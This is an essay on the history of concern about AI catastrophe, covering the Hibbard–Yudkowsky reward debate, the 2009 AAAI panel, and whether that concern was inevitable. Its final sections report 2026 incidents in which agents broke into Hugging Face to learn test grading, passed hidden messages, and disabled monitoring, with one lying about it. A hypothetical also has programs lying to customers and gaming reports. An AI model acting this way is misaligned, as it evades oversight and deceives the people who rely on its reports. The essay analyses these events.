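In a draft he circulated in 2006, Yudkowsky used Hibbard's proposal as an example of technical failure. He asked whether the machine would cover the galaxy with molecular smiley faces if the recogniser responded to a tiny picture of a smiley face as it did to a smiling person.

In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) answered that Yudkowsky was contradicting himself by describing a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human face. Yudkowsky (2006) replied by email that the machine's behavior would be stupid only by the standard of what the programmers wanted. He argued that the machine would not review its code and reject it for doing the wrong thing, because the code determines its goals.

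Yudkowsky gave a fuller argument in *Magical Categories*. Suppose that people train the recogniser on pictures of human smiles, labelled as smiles, and pictures of frowns, cats, boats and cars, labelled as something else. The machine could learn the rule "smiling people" or the rule "anything shaped like a smile, including a molecule". Both fit every label, because none of the pictures shows a molecular smiley face. If the machine learns the second rule, nobody discovers the mistake while it is too weak to make such molecules. Once it can make them, trillions of tiny smiles far outweigh a few people's frowns.

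Each man was right about a different part of the machine. Hibbard was right that a superintelligence would be able to tell a person from a smiley face. But in his design the reward depends on the recogniser, which comes from much simpler machines. The superintelligence would search for whatever the recogniser scores most highly, so accuracy on ordinary faces would not be enough. Since 2013, researchers have found that programs that classify ordinary photographs very well can make confident mistakes on pictures altered slightly to fool them.

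Hibbard had already revised his design in 2004 so that people would keep correcting the machine's idea of happiness as it learned. Yudkowsky objected that the machine might then manufacture things that resembled people saying "Yes, that's happiness!"

Hibbard never accepted the argument about smiley faces, but in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (Hibbard, 2012) he admitted a different mistake. The machine could increase its reward by modifying people to make them easier to satisfy. He credited the AI theorists Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey with describing the general problem, and said that the smiley-face argument was now moot. Calling it moot seems too generous to his original position, since in both cases the machine earns its reward by changing the world in a way that nobody wanted.

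AI companies now use a method that resembles Hibbard's. They train one model to predict which answers people will prefer, then reward a chatbot for answers this model scores highly. The method has helped make chatbots useful, which supports Hibbard's confidence in learning. It has also produced chatbots that flatter their users, a mild form of the fault Yudkowsky described.

The two men also disagreed about which problem was harder. In 2012 Hibbard said he worried less about a machine failing to learn human values than about it learning the values of its rich and powerful owners and dominating everyone else for their benefit. Many AI ethicists would agree. In his theory of superintelligence, democratic politics therefore mattered more than mathematics. He kept publishing technical papers but did not found an institute.

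### What mainstream AI researchers concluded

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then president of AAAI, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. AAAI asked it to address the "myths and potential realities" behind people's anxieties about the technology. Wallach and Allen (2009), in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, list 25 members, including well-known AI researchers such as Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell and Sebastian Thrun. The list includes none of the leading machine ethicists, although AAAI had hosted their symposium in 2005.

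After months of discussion by phone and email, the panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had met in 1975 to consider the dangers of altering genes. In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) stress that the biologists had suddenly gained a powerful new technique and had paused some of their experiments, whereas AI researchers openly called their own progress disappointing.

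The panel was sceptical about an intelligence explosion and any large-scale loss of control. It suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely. The report gives no probability and little argument for this view, so readers had to rely on the panellists' expertise. It mentions Kurzweil and Asimov but not Yudkowsky or Bostrom.

Despite their scepticism, the panellists recommended several kinds of research that AI safety researchers now do. They wanted better ways to verify how complex systems would behave, machines that could explain their goals and reasoning, and smooth transfers of control between machines and people. They also wanted work on how criminals and hostile governments might use AI, before there was any evidence of such attempts. Some wanted a clearer definition of "intelligence explosion" so that researchers could study how likely one was.

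About five years later, Bart Selman, the panel's other chair, described a change of opinion in *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides for the Future of Life Institute. He recalled that the warnings in 2009 came from outside AI and seemed alarmist. Since then, he said, a good fraction of AI researchers had come to think that human-level AI was approaching, mainly because machines were finally beginning to see and hear. Selman suggested safeguards such as provable limits on a system's behaviour and separate AI programs to monitor it. He emphasised progress in machine perception as the cause of the change, but Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared at about the same time and may also have contributed.

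The panel also led to the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which Stanford University hosts (Horvitz, 2014). The study covers AI's effects on society in general, so it is not specifically about catastrophic risk.

### Omohundro, Russell and Hinton

Steve Omohundro, Stuart Russell and Geoffrey Hinton took the danger more seriously than the panel did, but each had met people from the existential-risk tradition before giving his best-known warning.

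Omohundro reached his 2008 argument about self-protection and resources by applying economists' theory of rational choice to machines that can improve themselves. He had spoken at the Singularity Summit the year before, and he thanked Yudkowsky, among others, for commenting on his ideas. Bostrom developed the argument further, and many safety researchers now start from it.

Russell's interest is older, since he and Peter Norvig asked in the first edition of their textbook, in 1995, what would happen if AI researchers succeeded. But the 2009 edition discussed Yudkowsky's work on friendly AI, and in 2014 Russell issued a public warning with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Frank Wilczek and Max Tegmark. He argued that AI researchers had defined success as achieving whatever objective people supply, so that a more capable machine does more damage when the objective is wrong. In 2016 he founded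 a research centre at Berkeley to study machines that are uncertain about what people want, which is the idea behind "The Off-Switch Game", a paper he co-wrote. The centre's early funders included Open Philanthropy, so it was not independent of the existing movement.

Hinton is the best example of someone who knew the argument for years before acting on it. In 2015, *The New Yorker* reported a conversation in which Hinton told Bostrom that he expected governments to use advanced AI to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, and Hinton answered that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet". In 2023 he left Google and warned that machines might take control. The latest language models had impressed him, and he had come to think that digital minds have a great advantage because thousands of copies of a model can share what each one learns. Hinton gave the warning more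 authority, but a research programme already existed by then.

### Did they worry because they thought it was possible?

Nearly all these people believed that people could build a machine at least as capable as a person, while Bringsjord and Colin Allen doubted it and many fairness researchers thought it irrelevant to their work. So that belief is the most likely explanation for the difference between the groups. The table compares when people expected such machines with how they reacted.

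| Person | When they expected such machines | Reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Turing | Almost certainly within 1,000 years, if ever | Expected machines to take control |
| Good, in 1965 | Probably before 2000 | Hoped they would save humanity |
| Moravec | Within 50 years of 1988 | Welcomed them as successors |
| Vinge | Between 2005 and 2030 | Feared extinction |
| Kurzweil | About 2030 | Looked forward to merging with them |
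| Joy | Perhaps by 2030 | Wanted to give up the technology |
| Hibbard | Within about 100 years | Wanted regulation |
| Hinton, in 2015 | Not before 2070 | Continued his research |
| Hinton, in 2023 | Perhaps within 5 to 20 years | Left his job and warned the public |

The cases of Joy and Hinton support the explanation well, because each became alarmed after changing his mind about when the machines might arrive. Selman's account of his colleagues supports it too. But Hibbard wanted action on machines he thought might be a century away, so people did not have to believe the danger was near to want action.

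Expecting powerful new technology was also not enough to make people alarmed about it. Joy took his fears to Danny Hillis, a computer designer whose judgement he trusted, and Hillis replied that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) answered Joy by recommending ethical guidelines and oversight rather than giving up the research. In 2005, the machine ethicists Moor and Torrance were willing to assume human-level robots without treating them as a reason for alarm.

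Most of the believers who felt no alarm either expected the machines' goals to suit people or did not mind if they didn't. I. J. Good thought the machine might be docile, Kurzweil expected people to become part of it, and Moravec was content for robots to inherit the Earth. Yudkowsky at first wanted to speed up the arrival of superintelligence, but became alarmed when he stopped assuming it would be good. People apparently feared a takeover only if they believed the machines were possible, doubted that the machines' goals would be good by default, and cared whether humans kept control.

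People could fear a catastrophe without believing in superhuman machines. Wiener thought machines could be disastrous "even when machines do not in any way transcend man's intelligence", because they act too fast for people to correct them. The campaigners against autonomous weapons had a similar fear. Belief in human-level AI therefore helps explain who worried about machines taking over, but not who worried about disasters in general.

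These cases may also make belief look more important than it was, because people who issued warnings are easier to find than people who believed and said nothing. In the 1960s, several of the founders of AI expected machines to match people within a generation. Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Yet very few of the founders worked on keeping such machines under control, although they had the expertise and the funding.

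## Would concern about catastrophe have come anyway?

AI's progress has changed many people's minds, including Hinton's, about how soon thinking machines might arrive. Fear of catastrophe might therefore have spread by now even if Yudkowsky had never written anything. But people can also expect thinking machines without being alarmed by them, as Moor and Torrance did.

### Two arguments

People who think the concern was bound to come can argue like this:

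1. Sufficiently capable AI systems will sometimes deceive their supervisors or resist correction, and people will be able to see this happen.
2. People who see a serious danger organise to deal with it.
3. So once AI is capable enough, some community will organise around the danger, whatever question it started with.

The rival argument is that the concern was *contingent*, meaning that it depended on particular people and events:

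1. The question a community starts with affects what its members notice and how they interpret it.
2. Reviewers, funders and employers reward work on subjects they already respect.
3. So a community may have the evidence in front of it and take it for something else, and none need recognise the danger in time.

The history of the ozone layer offers some support for both views. Two chemists warned in 1974 that gases from spray cans and refrigerators could destroy ozone. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica, and within about two years governments had agreed a treaty. This is how we would expect people to behave if the inevitability argument is right. But NASA's satellites had already recorded the low readings, and its software had flagged them as probable errors. The danger was visible in the data before anybody looked at it properly, and scientists could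 make sense of the hole quickly because they already had a theory of how ozone could be destroyed.

The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because the inevitability argument does not depend on when concern would have arisen. It could be correct even if the first community to recognise the danger did so a year too late.

### A history in which nobody worried

Some people have tried to imagine this alternative history in detail. In one version, Yudkowsky never talks to Bostrom or to the future founders of AI companies, and Hinton and Russell never become worried. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic don't exist. Google, Microsoft and a few Chinese companies develop language models several years later than in reality, and sell them as a dull part of their cloud services.

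In this world, failures look like ordinary business trouble. A telephone company rewards its customer-service program for closing complaints quickly, and the program learns to tell customers that an engineer has already visited and found no fault. Another program, which manages warehouse robots, delays repairs until just after each reporting period ends, so results are excellent for the quarter and terrible the month after. Companies respond by buying better monitoring software, and a few laboratories begin to study why machines pursue the wrong goal, because breakdowns cost money. By 2028 people finally regard safety as urgent, but software already makes many of the decisions in finance, transport and industry.

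A story like this shows what someone who thinks the concern was contingent has to concede. In it, people discover the problem of the wrong goal even without Yudkowsky and come to think it urgent, but they do so late, by learning from products that have already failed. The story is not evidence, since its writer can make anything happen.

Critics of the story think a world without Yudkowsky and Bostrom would look much more like ours. Philosophy students were already arguing about whether machines could think, IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion in 1997, and Kurzweil and Moravec had published forecasts of human-level machines. Engineers who built a good chatbot would soon have wondered how much further they could take it. One such guess is that AI would now be six months to a year less advanced, and that people would pay less attention to alignment and the possibility of doom.

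Defenders of the story answer that people can neglect a good idea for decades. Engineers knew how to make solar panels long before companies invested heavily in them, and robot rebellion might have remained a subject for films.

The critics cite familiar talk of thinking machines, which gives us good reason to expect that somebody would try to build them but is much weaker evidence that the builders would have worried about controlling them. The machine ethicists in 2005 and the AAAI panel in 2009 knew about everything on the critics' list. Neither group took it as a reason to organise around loss of control, although the panel recommended some useful research.

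### Companies founded partly out of fear

Without Yudkowsky, AI would probably have developed at a different pace. DeepMind's founders met one of their first investors, Peter Thiel, through the Singularity Summit. Elon Musk and Sam Altman helped found OpenAI in 2015 partly because they feared what might happen if Google controlled advanced AI, and the people who left OpenAI to found Anthropic wanted to put more weight on safety. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

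Fear of superintelligence is therefore a confounder, because it increased the number of people working on safety and probably also made capable AI arrive sooner. Without it, there might have been fewer safety researchers but more time before capable AI arrived.

Without Yudkowsky, dangerous AI could have arrived later and still left people less time to prepare. Suppose, using hypothetical dates, that people began serious work on controlling AI in 2000 and that systems able to do enormous harm arrive in 2030. Suppose also that without him those systems would arrive in 2035, but nobody would start work until an incident frightened them in 2032. The time to prepare would then fall from 30 years to three.

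The interval between the first worrying behaviour and the first dangerous system could be shorter still if progress started late. A company that discovers in 2027 that larger models work much better can buy far better chips than were on sale in 2020, so it could pass quickly through stages that took several years in reality. But the interval could also be longer, because the later stages might have gone more slowly without OpenAI and Anthropic. Both were founded by people who did not want to leave AI to somebody less careful, and their rivalry has pushed every company to move faster.

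Nobody knows which effect is larger. The confounder matters less to the founder claim than to whether the field of AI safety has made the world safer. Someone could believe both that Yudkowsky was indispensable to the field and that he made AI more dangerous.

### Why did nobody else write it down?

Yudkowsky makes his own argument for contingency in *AGI Ruin* (2022), which lists 43 reasons to think that the first superintelligence would kill everyone or that people are failing to prevent this. He says he worked these reasons out unprompted, and complains that he had to write the list himself. He had been too busy to do so for about five years, and nobody else did it in that time. He concludes that humanity "still has only one gamepiece" able to write such a list.

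The complaint has some force. By 2022 AI safety had donors, institutes and many full-time researchers, all with good reason to want a clear account of what might go wrong. Yudkowsky had also held back some of his arguments to see whether others would produce them. He allows that someone else might have known all of this and been unable to write it clearly, but he doubts it.

But the list came much too late to test who could have discovered the danger. Anyone likely to think of these arguments in 2022 had probably read them on LessWrong years earlier, so they could no longer show that they would have thought of them independently. Researchers who knew that Yudkowsky had such a list in mind also had a reason to leave it to him. Some of them disagreed with it, and someone who thinks the problem is serious but solvable will not write a list of reasons why it is nearly hopeless. Paul Christiano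 published a long account of where he agreed and disagreed within the month, and safety researchers at DeepMind published theirs that summer.

Yudkowsky also built on other people's ideas. He had read Vinge, and he came to see the danger over years of arguing with others online, including Bostrom. Perhaps no one in that group would have reached the conclusion alone.

It is also puzzling that no established academic founded the field. Vinge, a professor, had set out much of the argument by 1993, but a self-taught writer in his twenties and a philosopher who had recently been a doctoral student were the ones who took it up. Some people think this is normal, because young outsiders have less to lose and are less shaped by existing methods. Others point out that John von Neumann was already a famous mathematician when he helped found game theory, and that a Stanford professor helped found modern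 public cryptography.

The difference may lie in what a newcomer could publish. Von Neumann had theorems, and the cryptographers had a method that other people could try to break. In 1993 someone who worried about superintelligence had no machine to test and no agreed mathematics, so a professor who took up the subject would have risked their reputation and had little to publish. This fits the second premise of the contingency argument and Michael Anderson's reasons for avoiding the subject a decade later. But the obstacle was temporary, because by 2016 Amodei and colleagues had found problems that an ordinary machine learning researcher could publish on.

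People may also have left the work to each other. One reader of Vinge's fiction began to worry about an AI takeover as a student in 1994, assumed that plenty of smarter people in AI would deal with it, and went into cryptography. If others reasoned the same way, many more people noticed the hazard than are on record. This is a difficulty for both arguments, because it suggests that the idea was easy to have but that having it was not enough to make someone work on the problem.

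### How much silence can tell us

Machine ethicists had been organised for about ten years by 2014 and had not made AI catastrophe a priority. This is evidence that concern about catastrophe was not inevitable, but its strength depends on how likely they would have been to give the subject low priority even if such concern was bound to arise.

We can illustrate this with invented probabilities, starting from the assumption that the two arguments are equally likely to be right. If concern was contingent, a community like this would very probably be silent by 2014, so we give silence a probability of 0.95. If concern was inevitable, silence was still likely because the machines of the time were so weak, so we give it 0.7. After we observe the silence, the probability that concern was contingent is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.7), or about 58 per cent.

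The table adds a second community. Its silence adds as much evidence as the first community's if the two are fully independent, and none if it is silent only because the first one is. The last row shows what would have followed if the first community had raised the alarm by itself.

| What we observe | Probability if inevitable | Probability if contingent | Contingency is now |
|---|---|---|---|
| One silent community | 0.70 | 0.95 | 58% |
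| A second silent one, fully independent | 0.70 | 0.95 | 65% |
| A second silent one, partly dependent | 0.85 | 0.97 | 61% |
| A second silent one, fully dependent | 1 | 1 | 58% |
| Instead, one community raises the alarm | 0.30 | 0.05 | 14% |

With these numbers, we would need eight silent and independent communities to be more than 90 per cent confident of contingency, and we have only two, which are not very independent. A single community that raised the alarm unprompted would have been far stronger evidence against contingency, because that would be surprising if concern were contingent. The numbers are also easy to dispute. Someone who thinks that hardly anyone could have seen the danger in the machines of 2014 might replace 0.7 with 0.9, and then the first silence raises our confidence in contingency only from 50 to 51 per cent.

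Silence about catastrophe would be stronger evidence today, unless dislike of the people who talk about existential risk could explain it. If concern is inevitable, a community that studies AI's harms should probably have reached it by now, so we might put its chance of still being silent at 0.2, against 0.8 if concern is contingent. Starting from even odds, silence would then raise the probability that concern is contingent to 80 per cent. But everyone in AI has now heard of existential risk, and many ethicists dislike the people who talk about it. If that dislike alone could keep a community quiet, silence is fairly likely even if concern was inevitable. Changing the 0.2 to 0.6 lowers the probability to 57 per cent, about the same as the estimate based on the machine ethicists.

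### What people made of the incidents of 2026

The machine ethicists of 2005 had no misbehaving agents to look at, but by the autumn of 2026 everybody did. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet during a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to learn how the test was graded. Others passed messages to each other through an old wiki, although they were not supposed to.

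ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two quieter cases that OpenAI disclosed in October. An agent doing a repair switched off automatic alerts to the company's security team. It had earlier been told not to send messages while searching a chat history, and treated this as a reason to stop the alerts. A second agent was moving a program and removed its monitoring so that the result would match a reference version, then told the user it had not. Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards. OpenAI thinks this might be "benign" over-persistence but has no explanation that it finds satisfactory.

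The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) warned in May that AI systems would become harder to oversee. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving agent were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) adds that one of the recent incidents happened during its own testing.

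These events are good evidence for the first premise of the inevitability argument. Capable systems did evade their supervisors, and in one case lied about it. But how visible this was depended on who was watching. Hugging Face would have had reason to investigate a break-in whatever the history of AI safety. When an agent leaves out a monitor while copying a program, it looks like a clerical error unless somebody has installed the monitor and thinks its removal is important. OpenAI was looking for such behaviour partly because safety researchers had warned about it for years.

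The evidence supports the second premise less well. People responded to the danger, but they did not agree on what it was. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) report in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that AI safety researchers mostly saw a crisis of alignment, security specialists saw a company that had neglected basic precautions, and much of the wider technology industry saw incompetence. The legal scholar Kate Klonick (2026) argues in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed It* that the Hugging Face break-in shows how self-serving hype leads regulators to the wrong remedies. Each group found in the same event the problem it already worked on, as the contingency argument predicts.

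The security specialists' reading would still have produced useful work. A company that treats a break-in by its own agents as a security failure will build stronger barriers, which might be enough for the agents of 2026. Safety researchers started by asking whether such barriers would hold a much more capable agent, and someone who thinks of the agent as faulty software has less reason to ask that.

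Kapoor and Narayanan are the most interesting case, because Narayanan comes from the fairness and accountability community. He wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning with Barocas and Hardt, who organised the Montreal workshop. He and Kapoor then became known for a project on AI products that do not work. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they argued that people should think of AI as a technology like electricity or the internet, not as a separate and possibly superintelligent species.

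After the incidents, they wrote that they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company is still developing and testing a model, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. They now see an urgent need for better ways to control agents, and they credit safety researchers with keeping up the pressure on companies. They have not adopted the existential-risk framing. They reject the assumption that an agent out of control is bound to be catastrophic, and would rather defend against specific dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. They are also somewhat reassured that the agents were caught while they were still bad at hiding what they had done.

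So evidence from real systems moved two previously sceptical researchers, much as the inevitability argument predicts. But that evidence was not the only influence on them. Their 2025 essay cites Bostrom in its first note because it was partly a reply to him. According to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), they turned later that year from AI's present effects to its medium-term future because the essay had been so influential. This shift came before any agent had broken into Hugging Face. They call the work they want done "AI control", a term that safety researchers had made popular.

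Other people with roots in AI ethics were taking part in safety work before the incidents. The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists Kapoor and Kasirzadeh among its writers, Narayanan among its senior advisers and Roel Dobbe among its reviewers. However, the ethicists joined a project whose priorities others had set. The first edition had dealt with bias, privacy and the environment, but the second left those topics out to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems.

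It is too early to judge either community by its publications. The FAccT conference usually meets in June and chooses its papers months before, so research on agents that misbehaved in the summer of 2026 would normally appear there in 2027. A machine ethicist could study the October cases, since both agents weighed up a safeguard and reached the wrong decision. A fairness researcher might ask who bears the losses when a company's agents break into somebody else's computers. Such papers would show that the communities were taking up the incidents, but they would be evidence of convergence on the founders' worry only if they also addressed what happens when the agent is too capable to catch.

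### What an early start bought

The incidents make it hard to believe that nobody would ever have worried about losing control of AI. Security specialists, journalists and governments would have had a break-in to explain even if nobody had written about superintelligence in 2001. It is harder to say how much later they would have started worrying and what they would have lacked.

They would have lacked institutions. Governments need more than a few months to set up a testing institute and learn to use it. Britain's grew out of a 2023 summit, and by 2026 it could warn in the spring that oversight was likely to weaken and report measurements by the winter. They would also have lacked some methods for stopping a machine from getting around its supervisors, and people who had already thought about how it might do so.

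Starting early also has drawbacks. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act before the evidence is in may be stuck with measures that do not work, while waiting may leave people unprotected. Early researchers face a similar problem. Much of what people wrote about superintelligence before 2012 assumed machines very different from today's language models, as Colin Allen had warned it might.

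Yudkowsky judges the results more harshly than most of the field's critics do. He says in *AGI Ruin* that his institute tried and failed to design a machine that would let people shut it down, and that AI safety was making no real progress on the problems most likely to kill everyone. If he is right, two extra decades produced rather little of the progress he wanted.

Some people credit the early start with giving the field a habit of careful reasoning, which it took from Yudkowsky's community. They think a safety movement that began in a panic would have followed whatever ideas were popular and avoided quarrels with its allies. This is possible, but most movements believe they reason better than others, and there is no second AI safety field to compare this one with.

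The practical methods are easier to assess. Kapoor and Narayanan think control techniques researchers already knew about would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI, founded partly out of concern for safety, had not put adequate ones in place.
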